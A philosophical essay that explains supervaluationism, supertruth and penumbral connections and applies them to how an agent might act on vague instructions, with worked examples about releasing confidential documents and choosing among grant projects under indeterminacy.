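# Supertruth and action under value ambiguity: should an agent act only on what every admissible precisification supports?

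## Vague words, precisifications and supertruth

A word is vague when it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Bald", "heap" and "child" are the stock examples, but nearly every word outside mathematics is vague. Supervaluationism is a theory of when sentences containing vague words are true. We could draw a sharp boundary for a vague word in many ways that are all faithful to its existing meaning. Supervaluationists hold that a sentence is true when it is true under every such boundary, and they call this supertruth. Bas van Fraassen devised the underlying method in 1966 for a different problem, names that refer to nothing. Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) gave the classic supervaluationist account of vagueness.

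The theory grew out of puzzles about logic, but it also suggests a policy for following vague instructions. Anyone told to "keep confidential documents private" or "avoid serious harm" will eventually meet a case where it is unclear whether the words apply. A cautious agent might then act only on what is true however one makes the words precise. Whether that is a sound policy, for a person or an AI system, depends a good deal on which ways of making the words precise count.

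### Vagueness and its neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* opens with the question of whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. Knowing more about anatomy would not settle this. People have only ever applied "decapitate" to victims with one head, so their usage doesn't determine whether it means "remove a head" or "make headless".

Vagueness differs from ignorance that further inquiry can cure. A boy who looks borderline obese until his mother works out his body mass index is a relative borderline case, because he is borderline only when judged by eye. In an absolute borderline case, no method of inquiry would help. An assistant that can't tell whether an attachment is confidential because it hasn't opened it should open it. The assistant faces vagueness only if it has read every page and the meaning of "confidential" still doesn't settle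 the question.

Fine separates vagueness from its other neighbours with three invented predicates of the natural numbers:

- n is nice₁ if n > 15, and n is not nice₁ if n < 13.
- n is nice₂ if and only if n > 15; and, as a separate definition, n is nice₂ if and only if n > 14.
- n is nice₃ if and only if n > 15.

The clauses for nice₁ leave 13, 14 and 15 open, so its meaning is incomplete, and Fine takes vagueness to be this deficiency of meaning. Nice₂ has too much meaning, because it has two complete definitions. They disagree about 15, which makes the word ambiguous. Nice₃ is merely general. It covers infinitely many numbers, and calling a number nice₃ gives little information about it, but the word has no borderline cases. Fine adds that "there are infinitely many nice₃ twin primes" might be undecidable but would still be neither vague nor ambiguous.

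A speaker who used an ambiguous word can say which of its literal senses she meant, but a speaker who used a vague word like "child" cannot make it literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. So when an assistant asks its user what a word meant, the user may be reporting what she had in mind all along (ambiguity) or deciding on the spot (vagueness). The assistant should treat these answers differently, but it may not be able to tell them apart.

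Supervaluationism has two main rivals. Epistemicists hold that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. On their view, "bald" has a boundary exact to a single hair, but nobody can find out where it lies. Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, so "Herbert is bald" might be true to degree 0.6.

### Precisifications and the definitions

A precisification is one complete way of making vague words precise, so that every sentence comes out true or false. Fine calls these complete specifications, and some authors prefer "sharpenings". Many precisifications change a word's meaning instead of completing it, such as one that counts a man with a full head of hair as bald. An admissible precisification respects everything the meaning already settles. In *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*, Roberts requires that the sharpened word apply to every clear case, apply to no clear non-case, and never apply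 to one thing while excluding another that clearly fits better.

Nice₁ illustrates these conditions. Its clauses leave three numbers undecided, so there are eight ways to complete the definition. If larger numbers are always better candidates than smaller ones, only four of these are admissible, with the predicate starting at 13, 14, 15 or 16. Fine calls such links between borderline cases penumbral connections. He officially treats admissibility as a primitive notion, which leaves open what makes a precisification admissible.

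With a list in hand, the rest is bookkeeping. As Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, describes it, one applies the ordinary rules for truth once for each admissible precisification and then compares the answers. Let P be the set of admissible precisifications, and let v(A, p) be 1 if sentence A is true on precisification p and 0 if it is false. Then:

- A is supertrue if v(A, p) = 1 for every p in P.
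- A is superfalse if v(A, p) = 0 for every p in P.
- A is indeterminate if v(A, p) = 1 for some p in P and v(A, p) = 0 for others.

Logicians often add an operator D, read as "definitely". DA is true when A is supertrue and false otherwise. "A is indeterminate" then becomes ¬DA ∧ ¬D¬A, or "not definitely A, and not definitely not A". ¬DA and D¬A are easy to confuse. ¬DA only denies that the matter is settled in favour of A, whereas D¬A means it is settled against A. An agent that inferred "definitely not confidential" from "not definitely confidential" would release every borderline document it met.

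The people who wrote the instruction used a vague word and had none of its precise versions in mind, so one might doubt that those versions tell us anything about what the instruction requires. David Sanford raised an objection of this kind in 1976. Varzi answers that it has force only if we treat precisifications as improved replacements for the language we speak. If the vague language is just a cluster of precise interpretations left open by usage, then we examine the language by examining the interpretations. Fine's reply is that the ways a word could be made more precise are already part of its meaning. Someone who understands "bald" knows that if Herbert is to count as bald, so must a man with fewer hairs.

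### Five documents

Suppose a company tells its assistant never to release confidential documents. It has five documents, a to e, ordered from least to most sensitive. Document a might be a published brochure, and e a file of customers' bank details. Suppose also that "confidential" has exactly three admissible precisifications. The confidential documents are b to e on p₁, c to e on p₂, and only d and e on p₃. "Releasable" means "not confidential".

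| Document | Confidential on p₁? | Confidential on p₂? | Confidential on p₃? | Status of "this document is confidential" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | no | no | no | superfalse: clearly releasable |
| b | yes | no | no | indeterminate |
| c | yes | yes | no | indeterminate |
| d | yes | yes | yes | supertrue: clearly confidential |
| e | yes | yes | yes | supertrue: clearly confidential |
| *Last releasable document* | *a* | *b* | *c* | *differs on each* |

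A real word would have many more than three precisifications, with no clear-cut list of them, but three are enough to show the behaviour that makes the theory both attractive and odd.

The sentence "c is confidential or c is not confidential" is supertrue even though neither half is, because the first half is true on p₁ and p₂ and the second is true on p₃. Every tautology of classical logic is likewise supertrue, because each precisification is an ordinary assignment of truth and falsity, and a tautology is true on all such assignments. There are no additional logical truths, since an ordinary classical model is the special case in which P has a single member. Contradictions such as "b is confidential and b is not" are superfalse. A three-valued logic that works out the value of a compound from the values of its parts loses these results, and would typically rate both example sentences as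 indefinite because their parts are.

A disjunction that is not a tautology can also be supertrue when neither disjunct is. "Either b is releasable or c is confidential" is true on p₁ because c is confidential, on p₃ because b is releasable, and on p₂ for both reasons.

The sentence "some document is the last releasable one" means that some document is releasable and the next in order of sensitivity is not. The sentence is supertrue because there is such a document on every precisification, namely a on p₁, b on p₂ and c on p₃. But no sentence of the form "the last releasable document is x" is supertrue. It is true on only one precisification when x is a, b or c, and it is superfalse when x is d or e.

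This feature is what lets supervaluationists answer the sorites paradox, the ancient argument that if one grain of wheat is not a heap, and one more grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, then no number of grains is a heap. An assistant could talk itself into a leak by the same route:

1. Document a is releasable.
2. If a document is releasable, so is the next one, which is only slightly more sensitive.
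3. Therefore e is releasable.

The general premise in line 2 is superfalse, because every precisification has a cut-off somewhere. "If a is releasable, so is b" fails on p₁ only, the step from b to c on p₂ only, and the step from c to d on p₃ only, so all three are indeterminate. The step from d to e is supertrue, because d is not releasable on any precisification. The generalisation is therefore false, although no single step in it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives the same diagnosis for heaps: the argument is valid and some premise fails to be true, but one cannot point to any particular step as the false one.

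### A truth without a true instance

Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, object that on the ordinary conception of truth, a true "there is" claim has a true instance, at least when everything under discussion has a name, and a true "either/or" claim has a true half. If you tell someone that a patch on the border of pink and red is pink or red, they will naturally ask "which?". There is no answer to give, and the speaker can see that ignorance is not the reason. Braun and Sider conclude that such sentences do not even seem true, so a theory that counts them as true misdescribes how we talk.

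In reply, Fine traces the resistance to two sources. The first is a feeling that any particular cut-off would be arbitrary. He points out that this feeling is not specific to vagueness. Some number of straws does not break the camel's back while one more does, and that number seems just as arbitrary. The second source is what he calls truth-value shift. The existential claim is true on each precisification because of some document, but the document changes from one precisification to the next, and we look for a single document that makes the claim true on all of them.

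Fine also offers an analogy with ambiguity. John has gone fishing, and someone says "John went to the bank or he did not". The sentence is true whether "bank" means a riverside or a place for money, so we can accept it without asking which is meant, even though neither half is true on both readings. The analogy supports Fine's view less than he thinks, since many philosophers, Braun and Sider among them, deny that an ambiguous sentence has any truth value until somebody disambiguates it.

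Rosanna Keefe defended supervaluationism in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000). According to Weatherson's *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"* (2003), she holds that an existential claim can be true even if none of its instances is. Drawing on Fine and Jamie Tappenden, she argues that our reluctance to assert such a claim has a pragmatic explanation, since we may decline to say something that is true. She also argues that every theory of vagueness has counterintuitive consequences, and that we should accept those of supervaluationism because it does better overall than its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this comparative defence risky. It doesn't remove the oddity of a true existential claim with no true instance, so it won't persuade someone who gives that oddity more weight than Keefe does.

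The operator D at least lets us state exactly where the two sides differ. Here L(x) means "x is the last releasable document". Supervaluationists accept D∃x L(x) (definitely, some document is the last) but reject ∃x D L(x) (some document is definitely the last). They maintain that only the second would amount to a sharp boundary.

This difference matters to an agent because the assistant has to choose a particular document to release, and D∃x L(x) supports sending b no more than sending c. A supertrue sentence can also be misleading to say. If the assistant told its manager "there is a last document that I can release", the manager would reasonably ask which one, and would feel misled to hear that there is no answer.

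### Whether truth is supertruth

The discussion so far has not assumed that supertruth is truth. Fine equated the two in 1975 ("Truth is super-truth"), partly because he thought anything stricter would be pedantic, since nobody has to choose a precise meaning for a sentence before calling it true if it is true whichever one they choose. On this view, if c is confidential on some admissible precisifications and not on others, the sentence "c is confidential" has a truth-value gap, meaning it is neither true nor false.

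Timothy Williamson, the leading epistemicist, argued against identifying truth with supertruth in his book *Vagueness* (1994). His core argument relies on a principle that Alfred Tarski made central to the theory of truth: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for any other sentence. We can apply this principle to document c.

1. "c is confidential" is true if and only if c is confidential.
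2. "c is not confidential" is true if and only if c is not confidential.
3. Either c is confidential or c is not confidential.
4. So either "c is confidential" is true or "c is not confidential" is true.

Line 3 is a tautology, and supervaluationists count keeping it as a strength of their view. But if truth is supertruth, line 4 is false, because c is indeterminate. At least one of the first two lines must then be rejected, and since c's case is symmetrical, it would be strange to reject only one. A sentence and the claim that it is true are then no longer freely interchangeable, and Williamson thinks that a notion of truth with this result is not truth.

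Keefe replies that the usual arguments for Tarski's principle are circular, because they assume from the start that there are no gaps. She adds that a weaker link survives: one can infer that a sentence is true from its supertruth, and vice versa. Other philosophers keep the precisifications but don't identify truth with supertruth. Williamson (2018), in *Supervaluationism and good reasoning*, discusses a version by Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin in which "true" obeys Tarski's principle on each precisification, so every sentence is true or false. He objects that its defenders have great difficulty saying how they differ from epistemicists. He also notes that Fine no longer holds the 1975 view.

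Roberts defends a position close to McGee and McLaughlin's. He points out that the answer to the sorites requires only that supertruth suffice for truth and superfalsity for falsity. It doesn't need the further claim that only supertrue sentences are true, which causes the trouble with Tarski's principle. Iacona, in *Vagueness and Relative Truth*, instead gives up plain truth for vague sentences. On this view, a sentence like "John is bald" is true only relative to one precisification or another. Braun and Sider agree that vague sentences are never strictly true, but they call a sentence approximately true when all its legitimate readings are true. They argue that approximate truth is normally all a responsible speaker or inquirer needs, because the differences between the readings seldom matter.

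The company with the five documents doesn't have to settle this dispute in the philosophy of language. Fine in 1975 would have said that "c is confidential" has no truth value. Roberts says that it has one but doesn't say which. Braun and Sider say that it is untrue, along with "e is confidential" and everything else with a vague word in it. All of them could draw up the same table, with the same last column. A rule that tells the assistant what to do when a claim holds on all, some or none of the admissible precisifications takes its input from that column, and it works the same whether or not the column is labelled "true". An epistemicist could also use the table, by treating p₁, p₂ and p₃ as candidates for the hidden boundary, though she would probably want to ask how likely each of them was. A policy for action needs the notion that D expresses, namely that a claim is settled on every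 admissible precisification.

Williamson's criticisms do contain a warning about inference for anyone who builds such a policy. If validity means that supertrue premises guarantee a supertrue conclusion, as Fine and Keefe hold, then "c is confidential" entails "c is definitely confidential", since whenever the premise is supertrue the conclusion is too. Likewise, "c is not confidential" entails "c is definitely not confidential". One of the two premises must hold, so ordinary reasoning by cases appears to show that c is either definitely confidential or definitely not. That conclusion is false, because c is indeterminate in the table. Supervaluationists therefore have to restrict reasoning by cases, along with conditional proof and proof by contradiction.

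Varzi and Roberts prefer a different definition, on which a valid argument preserves truth on each precisification taken separately. This saves the classical rules but invalidates the step from "confidential" to "definitely confidential", since document c is confidential on p₁ but not definitely confidential. The argument therefore fails under either definition, though at a different step. Williamson, building on work by Delia Graff Fara, argues that under the supertruth definition such failures arise even in reasoning without the word "definitely". An assistant makes this mistake if it reasons, "Either c is confidential, in which case I must clearly refuse, or it is not, in which case I may clearly send it, so one of the two is clearly right." It will then look for a verdict on c that the meaning of "confidential" does not determine.

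## Penumbral connections: what is settled about unsettled cases

The meaning of "confidential" leaves open whether document c is confidential, but it does settle that if b is confidential then c is too, because c is more sensitive than b. Fine calls such links penumbral connections, after the penumbra, or half-shadow, of borderline cases around a vague word. They are his main reason for preferring precisifications to a third truth value. They can also help an agent decide what to do when the word's meaning doesn't settle a case.

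### Pink and red

Fine imagines a blob whose colour lies on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indeterminate. Yet "the blob is pink and red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other, and "the blob is pink or red" is true, because that stretch of the spectrum contains no third colour. Precisifications give both results, because wherever we draw the line between pink and red, the blob falls on exactly one side of it.

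The obvious alternative is to treat "indeterminate" as a third truth value and work out compounds from a table. The best-known logic of this kind is Strong Kleene, named after the logician Stephen Kleene. To evaluate a compound, one replaces each indeterminate part with "true" and then with "false", in every combination. If the compound comes out the same each time, it has that value, and otherwise it is indeterminate. For "and", this produces the following table:

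| A and B | B true | B indeterminate | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | indeterminate | false |
| **A indeterminate** | indeterminate | indeterminate | false |
| **A false** | false | false | false |

The blob belongs in the middle cell. The conjunction would be true if both parts were true and false if either were false, so "pink and red" comes out indeterminate. "Pink or red" comes out indeterminate in the same way. The problem is that Strong Kleene evaluates each part separately, so it allows for the combination in which the blob is both pink and red, which no admissible precisification contains.

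A cleverer table would not help. Fine's argument runs:

1. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" is equivalent to "the blob is pink", so it is indeterminate.
2. Both of its parts are indeterminate, so the middle cell must contain "indeterminate".
3. "The blob is pink and the blob is red" also has two indeterminate parts, but it is false, so the middle cell must contain "false".

One cell can't hold both entries. The table for "or" has the same problem, since "pink or pink" is indeterminate and "pink or red" is true. Anyone suspicious of the repetition in line 1 can use another of Fine's examples, in which the blob is also a borderline case of "small". "Pink and small" is indeterminate because we could sharpen the words so that the blob was clearly both, which we could not do for "pink and red".

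Fine points out that possibility behaves in the same way. A coin may land heads, it may land tails, and it may rain. Heads and rain can happen together, but heads and tails cannot, so knowing that two things are each possible is not enough to tell whether they are possible together.

Replacing the third value with degrees of truth doesn't obviously help. If "pink", "red" and "small" all apply to the blob to degree 0.5, the usual rule gives a conjunction the lower of its parts' values, so "pink and red" and "pink and small" both get 0.5. Another rule adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, which makes "pink and red" wholly false, as it should be, but also makes "pink and small" wholly false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related difficulty with hedging. We may be unwilling to say that a man is tall, or that he is of average height, but happy to say that he is one or the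 other. If a disjunction is only as true as its truest part, we should be no more willing to assert it than to assert that part alone.

Degree theorists still reject this objection. Smith (2017), in *Undead argument*, complains that philosophers and linguists have repeated it since the 1970s despite several rebuttals. Braun and Sider dispute the data, denying that "pink or red" even seems true of a borderline patch. But it is harder to dispute that nothing can be both pink and red, and an agent that left this open would have missed part of what the words mean.

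### Links within a word and between words

Fine calls a connection internal when it links borderline cases of a single word, as with Herbert and the man with fewer hairs. An external connection links different words that share borderline cases, as when counting the blob as red rules out counting it as pink. The distinction is not very clear. Fine lists "if sociology is to be a science, then so is psychology" as an external connection, though it looks like a link between two cases of "science".

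He also counts "the blob is pink and not pink" as false through penumbral connection, although it would be false whatever "pink" meant. *Supervaluationism, Penumbral Connections, and the Nature of Higher-Order Vagueness*, a Virginia Tech thesis, objects that this makes the notion too broad, because it includes plain truths of logic. The objection is a good one for agents. Any system that reasons classically can derive "not both confidential and not confidential" from logic alone, but it has to learn that customers' home addresses are at least as confidential as their postcodes.

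### Using the connections

Both b and c are confidential on p₁, only c is on p₂, and neither is on p₃. No precisification makes b confidential and c releasable. If the assistant withholds b as confidential and sends c in the same email, it has therefore made at least one mistake wherever the line falls. Sending c is a mistake on p₁, withholding b is a mistake on p₃, and both are mistakes on p₂. A manager could object to the email without having any view on where the line should be. The objection no longer applies if the assistant left b out for another reason, such as nobody having asked for it.

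The connection also lets us rank the two documents. Suppose a regulator requires the company to release exactly one of them. The instruction never to release confidential documents still applies, and the table shows where each choice would breach it.

| | Release b, withhold c | Release c, withhold b |
|---|---|---|
| **On p₁** | breach | breach |
| **On p₂** | no breach | breach |
| **On p₃** | no breach | no breach |

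Releasing b is never worse than releasing c, and on p₂ it is better. The assistant can therefore choose b without knowing which precisification to favour or how likely any of them is, even though both documents are "indeterminate". This doesn't make releasing b acceptable when the assistant doesn't have to release anything. The comparison depends on b and c lying on one scale. If the alternative to b were a list of staff birthdays, we might sharpen "confidential" to cover commercial plans but not birthdays, or the other way round, so neither release would be at least as good as the other on every precisification.

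Connections also let a ruling on one document settle others. If the manager rules that b is confidential, only p₁ remains, and c must be confidential too. If she rules that c is releasable, only p₃ remains, and b is releasable. But ruling that c is confidential leaves b open, and ruling that b is releasable leaves c open.

Connections spare the assistant more questions as the number of cases grows. A hundred borderline documents in a single order of sensitivity leave 101 places for the line. An assistant that always asked about the middle document of those still open would find the line in at most seven questions. Without connections, it would have to ask about all hundred. The manager might not want to draw so exact a line, though. Fine points out that adding a connection can make a language more precise without settling any case. His example is requiring that everything scarlet be red,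 in a language where nothing previously linked the two words. The manager could likewise say "treat drafts the same way as the final version" and leave open which final versions are confidential.

The assistant loses these connections if it judges each document alone and keeps only one label for each: "no" for a, "unsure" for b and c, "yes" for d and e. The labels are correct, but they don't rule out withholding b and sending c, and they give no reason to release b before c. After a ruling that b is confidential, c is still labelled "unsure". Strong Kleene loses the connections in the same way.

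Numerical scores recover some of the information the labels lose. If the three precisifications had equal weight, b would score 1/3 for confidentiality and c would score 2/3, which is enough to prefer releasing b. But an assistant that treated the scores as independent would give "b is confidential and c is not" a score of 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, when it should be zero. To avoid this error, it has to track which verdicts each precisification gives together.

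### Does precision break the meaning?

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated*, use penumbral connections to argue against supervaluationism, the theory those connections were meant to support. Supervaluationists reject any precisification on which something is both red and pink, presumably because "nothing red is pink" is a conceptual truth, and making a word precise shouldn't violate conceptual truths about it. Suppose Al has hair on one ninth of his head, and there is no fact of the matter whether he is bald. Fodor and Lepore argue that no discovery about the world or about English could show that people with that much hair are definitely bald, so it is a conceptual truth that Al's case is unsettled. But every precisification settles his case, and so violates that conceptual truth. If they are right, "bald" has no admissible precisifications.

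Fodor and Lepore consider several replies, one of which is that logicians ignore conceptual truths all the time, for instance when they ask a student whether "everything is a round square" follows from "something is a round square". Fodor and Lepore answer that the student can ignore what "round" and "square" mean because the validity of the argument doesn't depend on it. But vagueness comes from the meanings of words, so a theory of vagueness can't ignore those meanings.

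Fine and Michael Dummett reply instead that sharpening a word preserves its meaning as long as every clear case keeps its verdict. Fodor and Lepore test this on the calendar. If we skipped a day, so that the third of next month fell on a Tuesday instead of a Monday, "Tuesday" would apply to different days but keep its meaning. If we abolished Tuesday and had Wednesday follow Monday, the weekday words would change their meaning, because part of that meaning is that a week has seven days. On their view, a sharpening has to preserve the conceptual truths, and whether it preserves the clear cases is irrelevant. One could concede that the sharpened language is no longer quite English but maintain that it is close enough for us to learn something from it. Fodor and Lepore reply that they cannot see how a language without vagueness could help us understand one that has it.

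Supervaluationists can give a better answer using the operator D, "definitely". The conceptual truth about Al is that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, which depends on the whole set of precisifications. Al is bald on some and not on others, so "Al is not definitely bald" is true on every one, including those on which he is bald. Each precisification is therefore consistent with the conceptual truth. Fodor and Lepore could insist that "there is no fact of the matter whether Al is bald" means something stronger, which excludes his being bald even on a single precisification. A theorist who identifies truth with supertruth will find this objection hard to resist, but it has less force against Roberts, who allows that a borderline claim may be true without being definitely true. Jones argues in *On Supervaluations, Meaning and Consequence* that everyone should accept supervaluationism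 as an application of the standard theory of logical consequence, but that explaining what vagueness is takes a further claim, that vague words are underspecified.

One of Fodor and Lepore's replies matters for agents even if the main objection fails. They deny that precisification must be possible just because we can stipulate that people with Al's amount of hair are bald, since a stipulation often means only that one thing is to count as another for some purpose. Ketchup may count as a vegetable for a school lunch programme, and coaches may count as players on an official roster. Such rulings can contradict even clear cases, so they needn't respect penumbral connections either. A caterer told that ketchup counts as a vegetable should infer nothing about mustard. If the manager says that b is confidential, the assistant may conclude that c is too, but it should ask about c if she says "count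 b as confidential for this client".

### Fine's later view

Fine himself gave up supervaluationism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kit Fine*, he did so because of an argument he published in 2008 that appears to prove vagueness is impossible. He concluded that no standard account, including supervaluationism, could satisfactorily explain where the proof goes wrong. He proposed a replacement in *The possibility of vagueness* (2015) and developed it in his short book *Vagueness: A Global Approach* (2020).

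If we demand a yes or no on whether each of the five documents is confidential, there are 32 possible sets of answers. Twenty-six are wrong because they call some document confidential and a more sensitive one releasable. Three more get a clear case wrong, by calling all five confidential, none of them, or only e. The remaining three are p₁, p₂ and p₃. A supervaluationist says that one of these three is correct, though none is definitely correct. Fine now denies all three as well, at least where neighbouring documents differ only slightly, because each draws a sharp line between neighbours. He thinks we should be able to say that there is no such line. Supervaluationists can only decline to assert that it lies in any particular place, which he calls "extraordinary and quite counter-intuitive". He also doesn't think it helps to say that there is no definite line, since that leaves a sharp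 boundary around the definitely confidential documents.

Classical logic does not allow us to deny all 32 sets of answers, so Fine changes the logic. In his new logic, we can't deny of any single document that it is either confidential or not, but we can deny that this holds of all the documents together. He compares vagueness to the unevenness of a row of stepping stones, which belongs to the row and not to any one stone. Carmichael explains in *Review of Vagueness* that no member of a series is then indeterminate independently of the rest. The theory no longer includes borderline cases in the sense used since Fine's 1975 paper.

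In place of precisifications Fine has uses of the language, which we can picture as speakers who apply a word to some things, deny it of others and say nothing about the rest. Two uses are compatible if they do not conflict. "Not A" is true on a use when A is true on no use compatible with it. Compatibility doesn't pass along a chain. In a series of ever hairier men, take three speakers:

- The first calls men 1 to 50 bald, and men from 52 on not bald.
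- The second calls men 1 to 48 bald, and men from 52 on not bald.
- The third calls men 1 to 48 bald, and men from 50 on not bald.

The second speaker conflicts with neither of the others, but the first and third disagree about man 50.

This logic makes it harder to carry a ruling from one case to another, because "not B" no longer follows from "A" and "not both A and B". Williamson's review of the book in *Mind* illustrates this with a patch on the border of red and orange and a model with two compatible uses. The patch is red on the first use and orange on the second, and never both. Yet "the patch is not orange" isn't true on the first use, because the patch is orange on the other, compatible use. In his everyday example, you know that Janet will be at the party and that Janet and John won't both be there, but Fine's logic doesn't let you deduce that John will stay away.

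If-then reasoning remains valid, so the company's wording of its connections matters. From "If b is confidential, so is c" and a ruling that b is confidential, the assistant can still infer that c is confidential. It cannot infer this from the same ruling and "Never treat b as confidential and c as not confidential", because it could obey that rule by giving no verdict on c. The two rules are equivalent in classical logic. Fine still accepts conditionals that follow the order of the series, such as that a man is bald if his slightly hairier neighbour is. The assistant therefore still has a reason to release b before c, because if releasing b would be a breach, so would releasing c.

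The new theory also has problems. Williamson notes that the patch is a single object, so indeterminacy with two colour words looks very like the old borderline case. Ditter (2020), in *Fine on the Possibility of Vagueness*, argues that Fine no longer escapes his own impossibility proof once the language includes a form of negation that permits proof by contradiction.

The two theories also differ on an assistant that has to sort every document into one of two folders. Roy Sorensen points out in his *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review that a supervaluationist can take comfort in having matched some admissible precisification. On Fine's later theory, any complete set of answers breaks a rule of meaning that requires us to suspend judgement somewhere. But the assistant can suspend judgement about c and still have to put c in a folder. A company could state connections as conditionals,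 as Fine does, without accepting the rest of his theory, and this loses nothing in classical logic.

### Learning connections that people dispute

The documents were an easy case because they came in a single order. On Fine's 1975 account, speakers grasp all of a word's precisifications together, from a common basis and common constraints, rather than learning them one by one. He likens a vague word to an unfinished picture with marginal notes for completing it. For "red", the notes amount to a sliding scale of shades. "Chair" and "game" have no such scale, and we have to approach their precise versions through rougher properties. "Harm" and "consent" are surely more like "game" than "red".

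Suppose a clinic's assistant may share a patient's records only with consent. One patient ticked a box after reading a summary. Another left a pre-ticked box unchanged. A third read everything and ticked the box, but believed she would otherwise lose her treatment. Almost anyone would agree that if the second patient consented, so did the first. The assistant can therefore rank the first two cases, but it can't rank the second against the third, because someone who thinks consent is mainly a matter of paying attention will find the second weaker, and someone who thinks it is mainly a matter of freedom from pressure will find the third weaker.

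An agent could try to learn such connections from people's judgements if it kept each person's judgements together. Suppose three managers draw the line for "confidential" at p₁, p₂ and p₃. One calls b confidential, two call c confidential, and none calls b confidential and c releasable. In a second group of three, one manager calls only b confidential and the other two call only c confidential. Both groups give b one vote and c two, but the manager in the second group who calls only b confidential breaks the connection. A dataset that records only the totals, or only the majority's label for each document, can't distinguish the groups.

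It would often work better to ask about the connection directly, with a question such as "If you counted b as confidential, would you have to count c as well?" People who disagree about both documents may agree about that. Asking directly also avoids a problem with collecting verdicts one at a time, which Sorensen describes in connection with the philosopher Diana Raffman's work. People who judge a series of gradually changing shapes switch their answer at different points depending on which end they started from. Someone might therefore call b confidential on Monday and c releasable on Tuesday without rejecting the connection between them. Also, even if 30 people give their verdicts and none breaks a supposed connection, nearly a tenth of the population could still reject it.

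An assistant that assumes a disputed connection will be confident without good reason, and one that ignores a real connection will be unable to choose when it could have. Suppose people disagree about the link between b and c because some think that b, though less commercially sensitive, contains a promise of secrecy that c lacks. We should then add a fourth precisification on which b is confidential and c is not. Releasing b is worse than releasing c on that precisification, so the reason for preferring b to c no longer holds.

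With value words, the disputed connections are often the ones that would settle the most cases. One example is the external connection "if someone consented to a risk, then what results does not harm them". Most people would say that a boxer who agreed to a fight and came out of it with a broken jaw was harmed, even if nobody wronged him. A developer who built that connection into an assistant would be adding a rule to the word "harm", much as Fine's speakers add the rule that scarlet things are red. She may have good reasons for the rule, but she could not defend it by saying that it was already part of what "harm" means.

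## Rules of action built on agreement among precisifications

An agent that acts only on what every admissible precisification supports must know what the precisifications have to agree on. They might agree that an option is best, that it is acceptable, or only that it is better than some other option. Philosophers and decision theorists have built rules on each kind of agreement, and these rules can lead the same agent, with the same precisifications, to different actions.

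### Four ways to spend a grant

Suppose a council tells an agent to spend a small grant on helping as many needy families as it can. Suppose also that "needy" has exactly two admissible precisifications. On p₁ a family is needy if its income is low, and on p₂ it is needy if its housing is bad. The grant will pay for one of four projects:

- A: cash payments to ten families with low incomes and decent homes.
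- B: repairs to the damp homes of ten families with reasonable incomes.
- C: a support worker for four families who have low incomes and bad housing.
- D: the same support worker on shorter hours, for three of those four families.

The families in A and B are borderline cases of "needy", and those in C and D are clear cases. Each precisification p has its own utility function, which gives each option x a score u_p(x) by counting needy families.

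| Project | Needy families helped on p₁ | Needy families helped on p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, the philosopher Robert Williams (2014) derives utility functions in the same way for a case in which Alpha is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. The person who comes out, Omega, will be so altered that it is indeterminate whether he is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself, and a broker offers him an investment that would make Omega rich but deprive Alpha of his last party. If Omega is Alpha, investing scores 100 and refusing scores 10. If Omega is someone else, investing scores −100 and refusing scores −90, because Alpha's life ends at the Cabinet and refusing at least lets him have the party. Alpha already knows everything that will happen, so he can't find out which pair of scores to use by inquiring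 further.

Four rules that an agent might follow in such cases are:

| Rule | The rule allows option x when | Projects it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Best on all | for every p, u_p(x) ≥ u_p(y) for every option y | none |
| Permissible on all | for every p, x meets the standard of permissibility on p | C and D, if the standard is a score of at least 3 |
| Caprice | for at least one p, u_p(x) ≥ u_p(y) for every option y | A and B |
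| Pairwise unanimity | there is no single option y with u_p(y) > u_p(x) for every p | A, B and C |

No two of them allow the same projects.

### Best on all, or good enough on all

The most literal reading of "act only on shared verdicts" is to do only what is best on every precisification. Here A is best on p₁ and B is best on p₂, so the rule permits no project. Yet "A or B is the best project" is supertrue, because A makes it true on p₁ and B makes it true on p₂. In the same way, "some document is the last releasable one" was true on each precisification because of a different document. The agent could assure the council that the best project is either A or B and still have no shared verdict for either one.

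This happens in small decisions as well as contrived ones. Mahtani, in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, imagines a bet that costs 35p and pays £1 if your neighbour has a tin of sardines in the cupboard. Nobody's confidence in this is exact to three decimal places, and Mahtani suggests that the word "credence", meaning degree of confidence, is vague. If your credence is 0.351 on one precisification and 0.349 on another, accepting the bet is best on the first and refusing it is best on the second. Mahtani counts this as a problem because it seems that every decision should include at least one supertruly rational choice.

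Bradley makes a similar complaint in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, that rules which often select nothing give an agent no help. He discusses an even more demanding rule, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed and later gave up, on which an option's lowest score must be at least as high as every rival's highest score. An option that scores 10 and 5 on two precisifications would fail this test against one that scores 6 and 4, although it is better on both.

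An agent that does only what is best on all precisifications therefore needs a default action for cases where no option is best on all of them. If the default is to keep the money, the agent helps no families on either p₁ or p₂, and Project C would have been better on both. The rule can thus lead the agent to an outcome that is worse on every precisification than one it could have chosen.

The agent could instead do only what is permissible on all precisifications. This rule needs a standard of permissibility. If only the best project is permissible, the rule is the same as before. If a project is permissible when it helps at least three needy families, C and D pass. Raising the standard to four leaves only C, and raising it to five leaves nothing. The result depends largely on the standard, which the theory of vagueness does not supply. The standard also has to be applicable on every precisification.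 A threshold of three families means the same thing on p₁ and p₂, but if one precisification counted families and another counted hours of hardship, the council would have to set two standards and explain why they matched.

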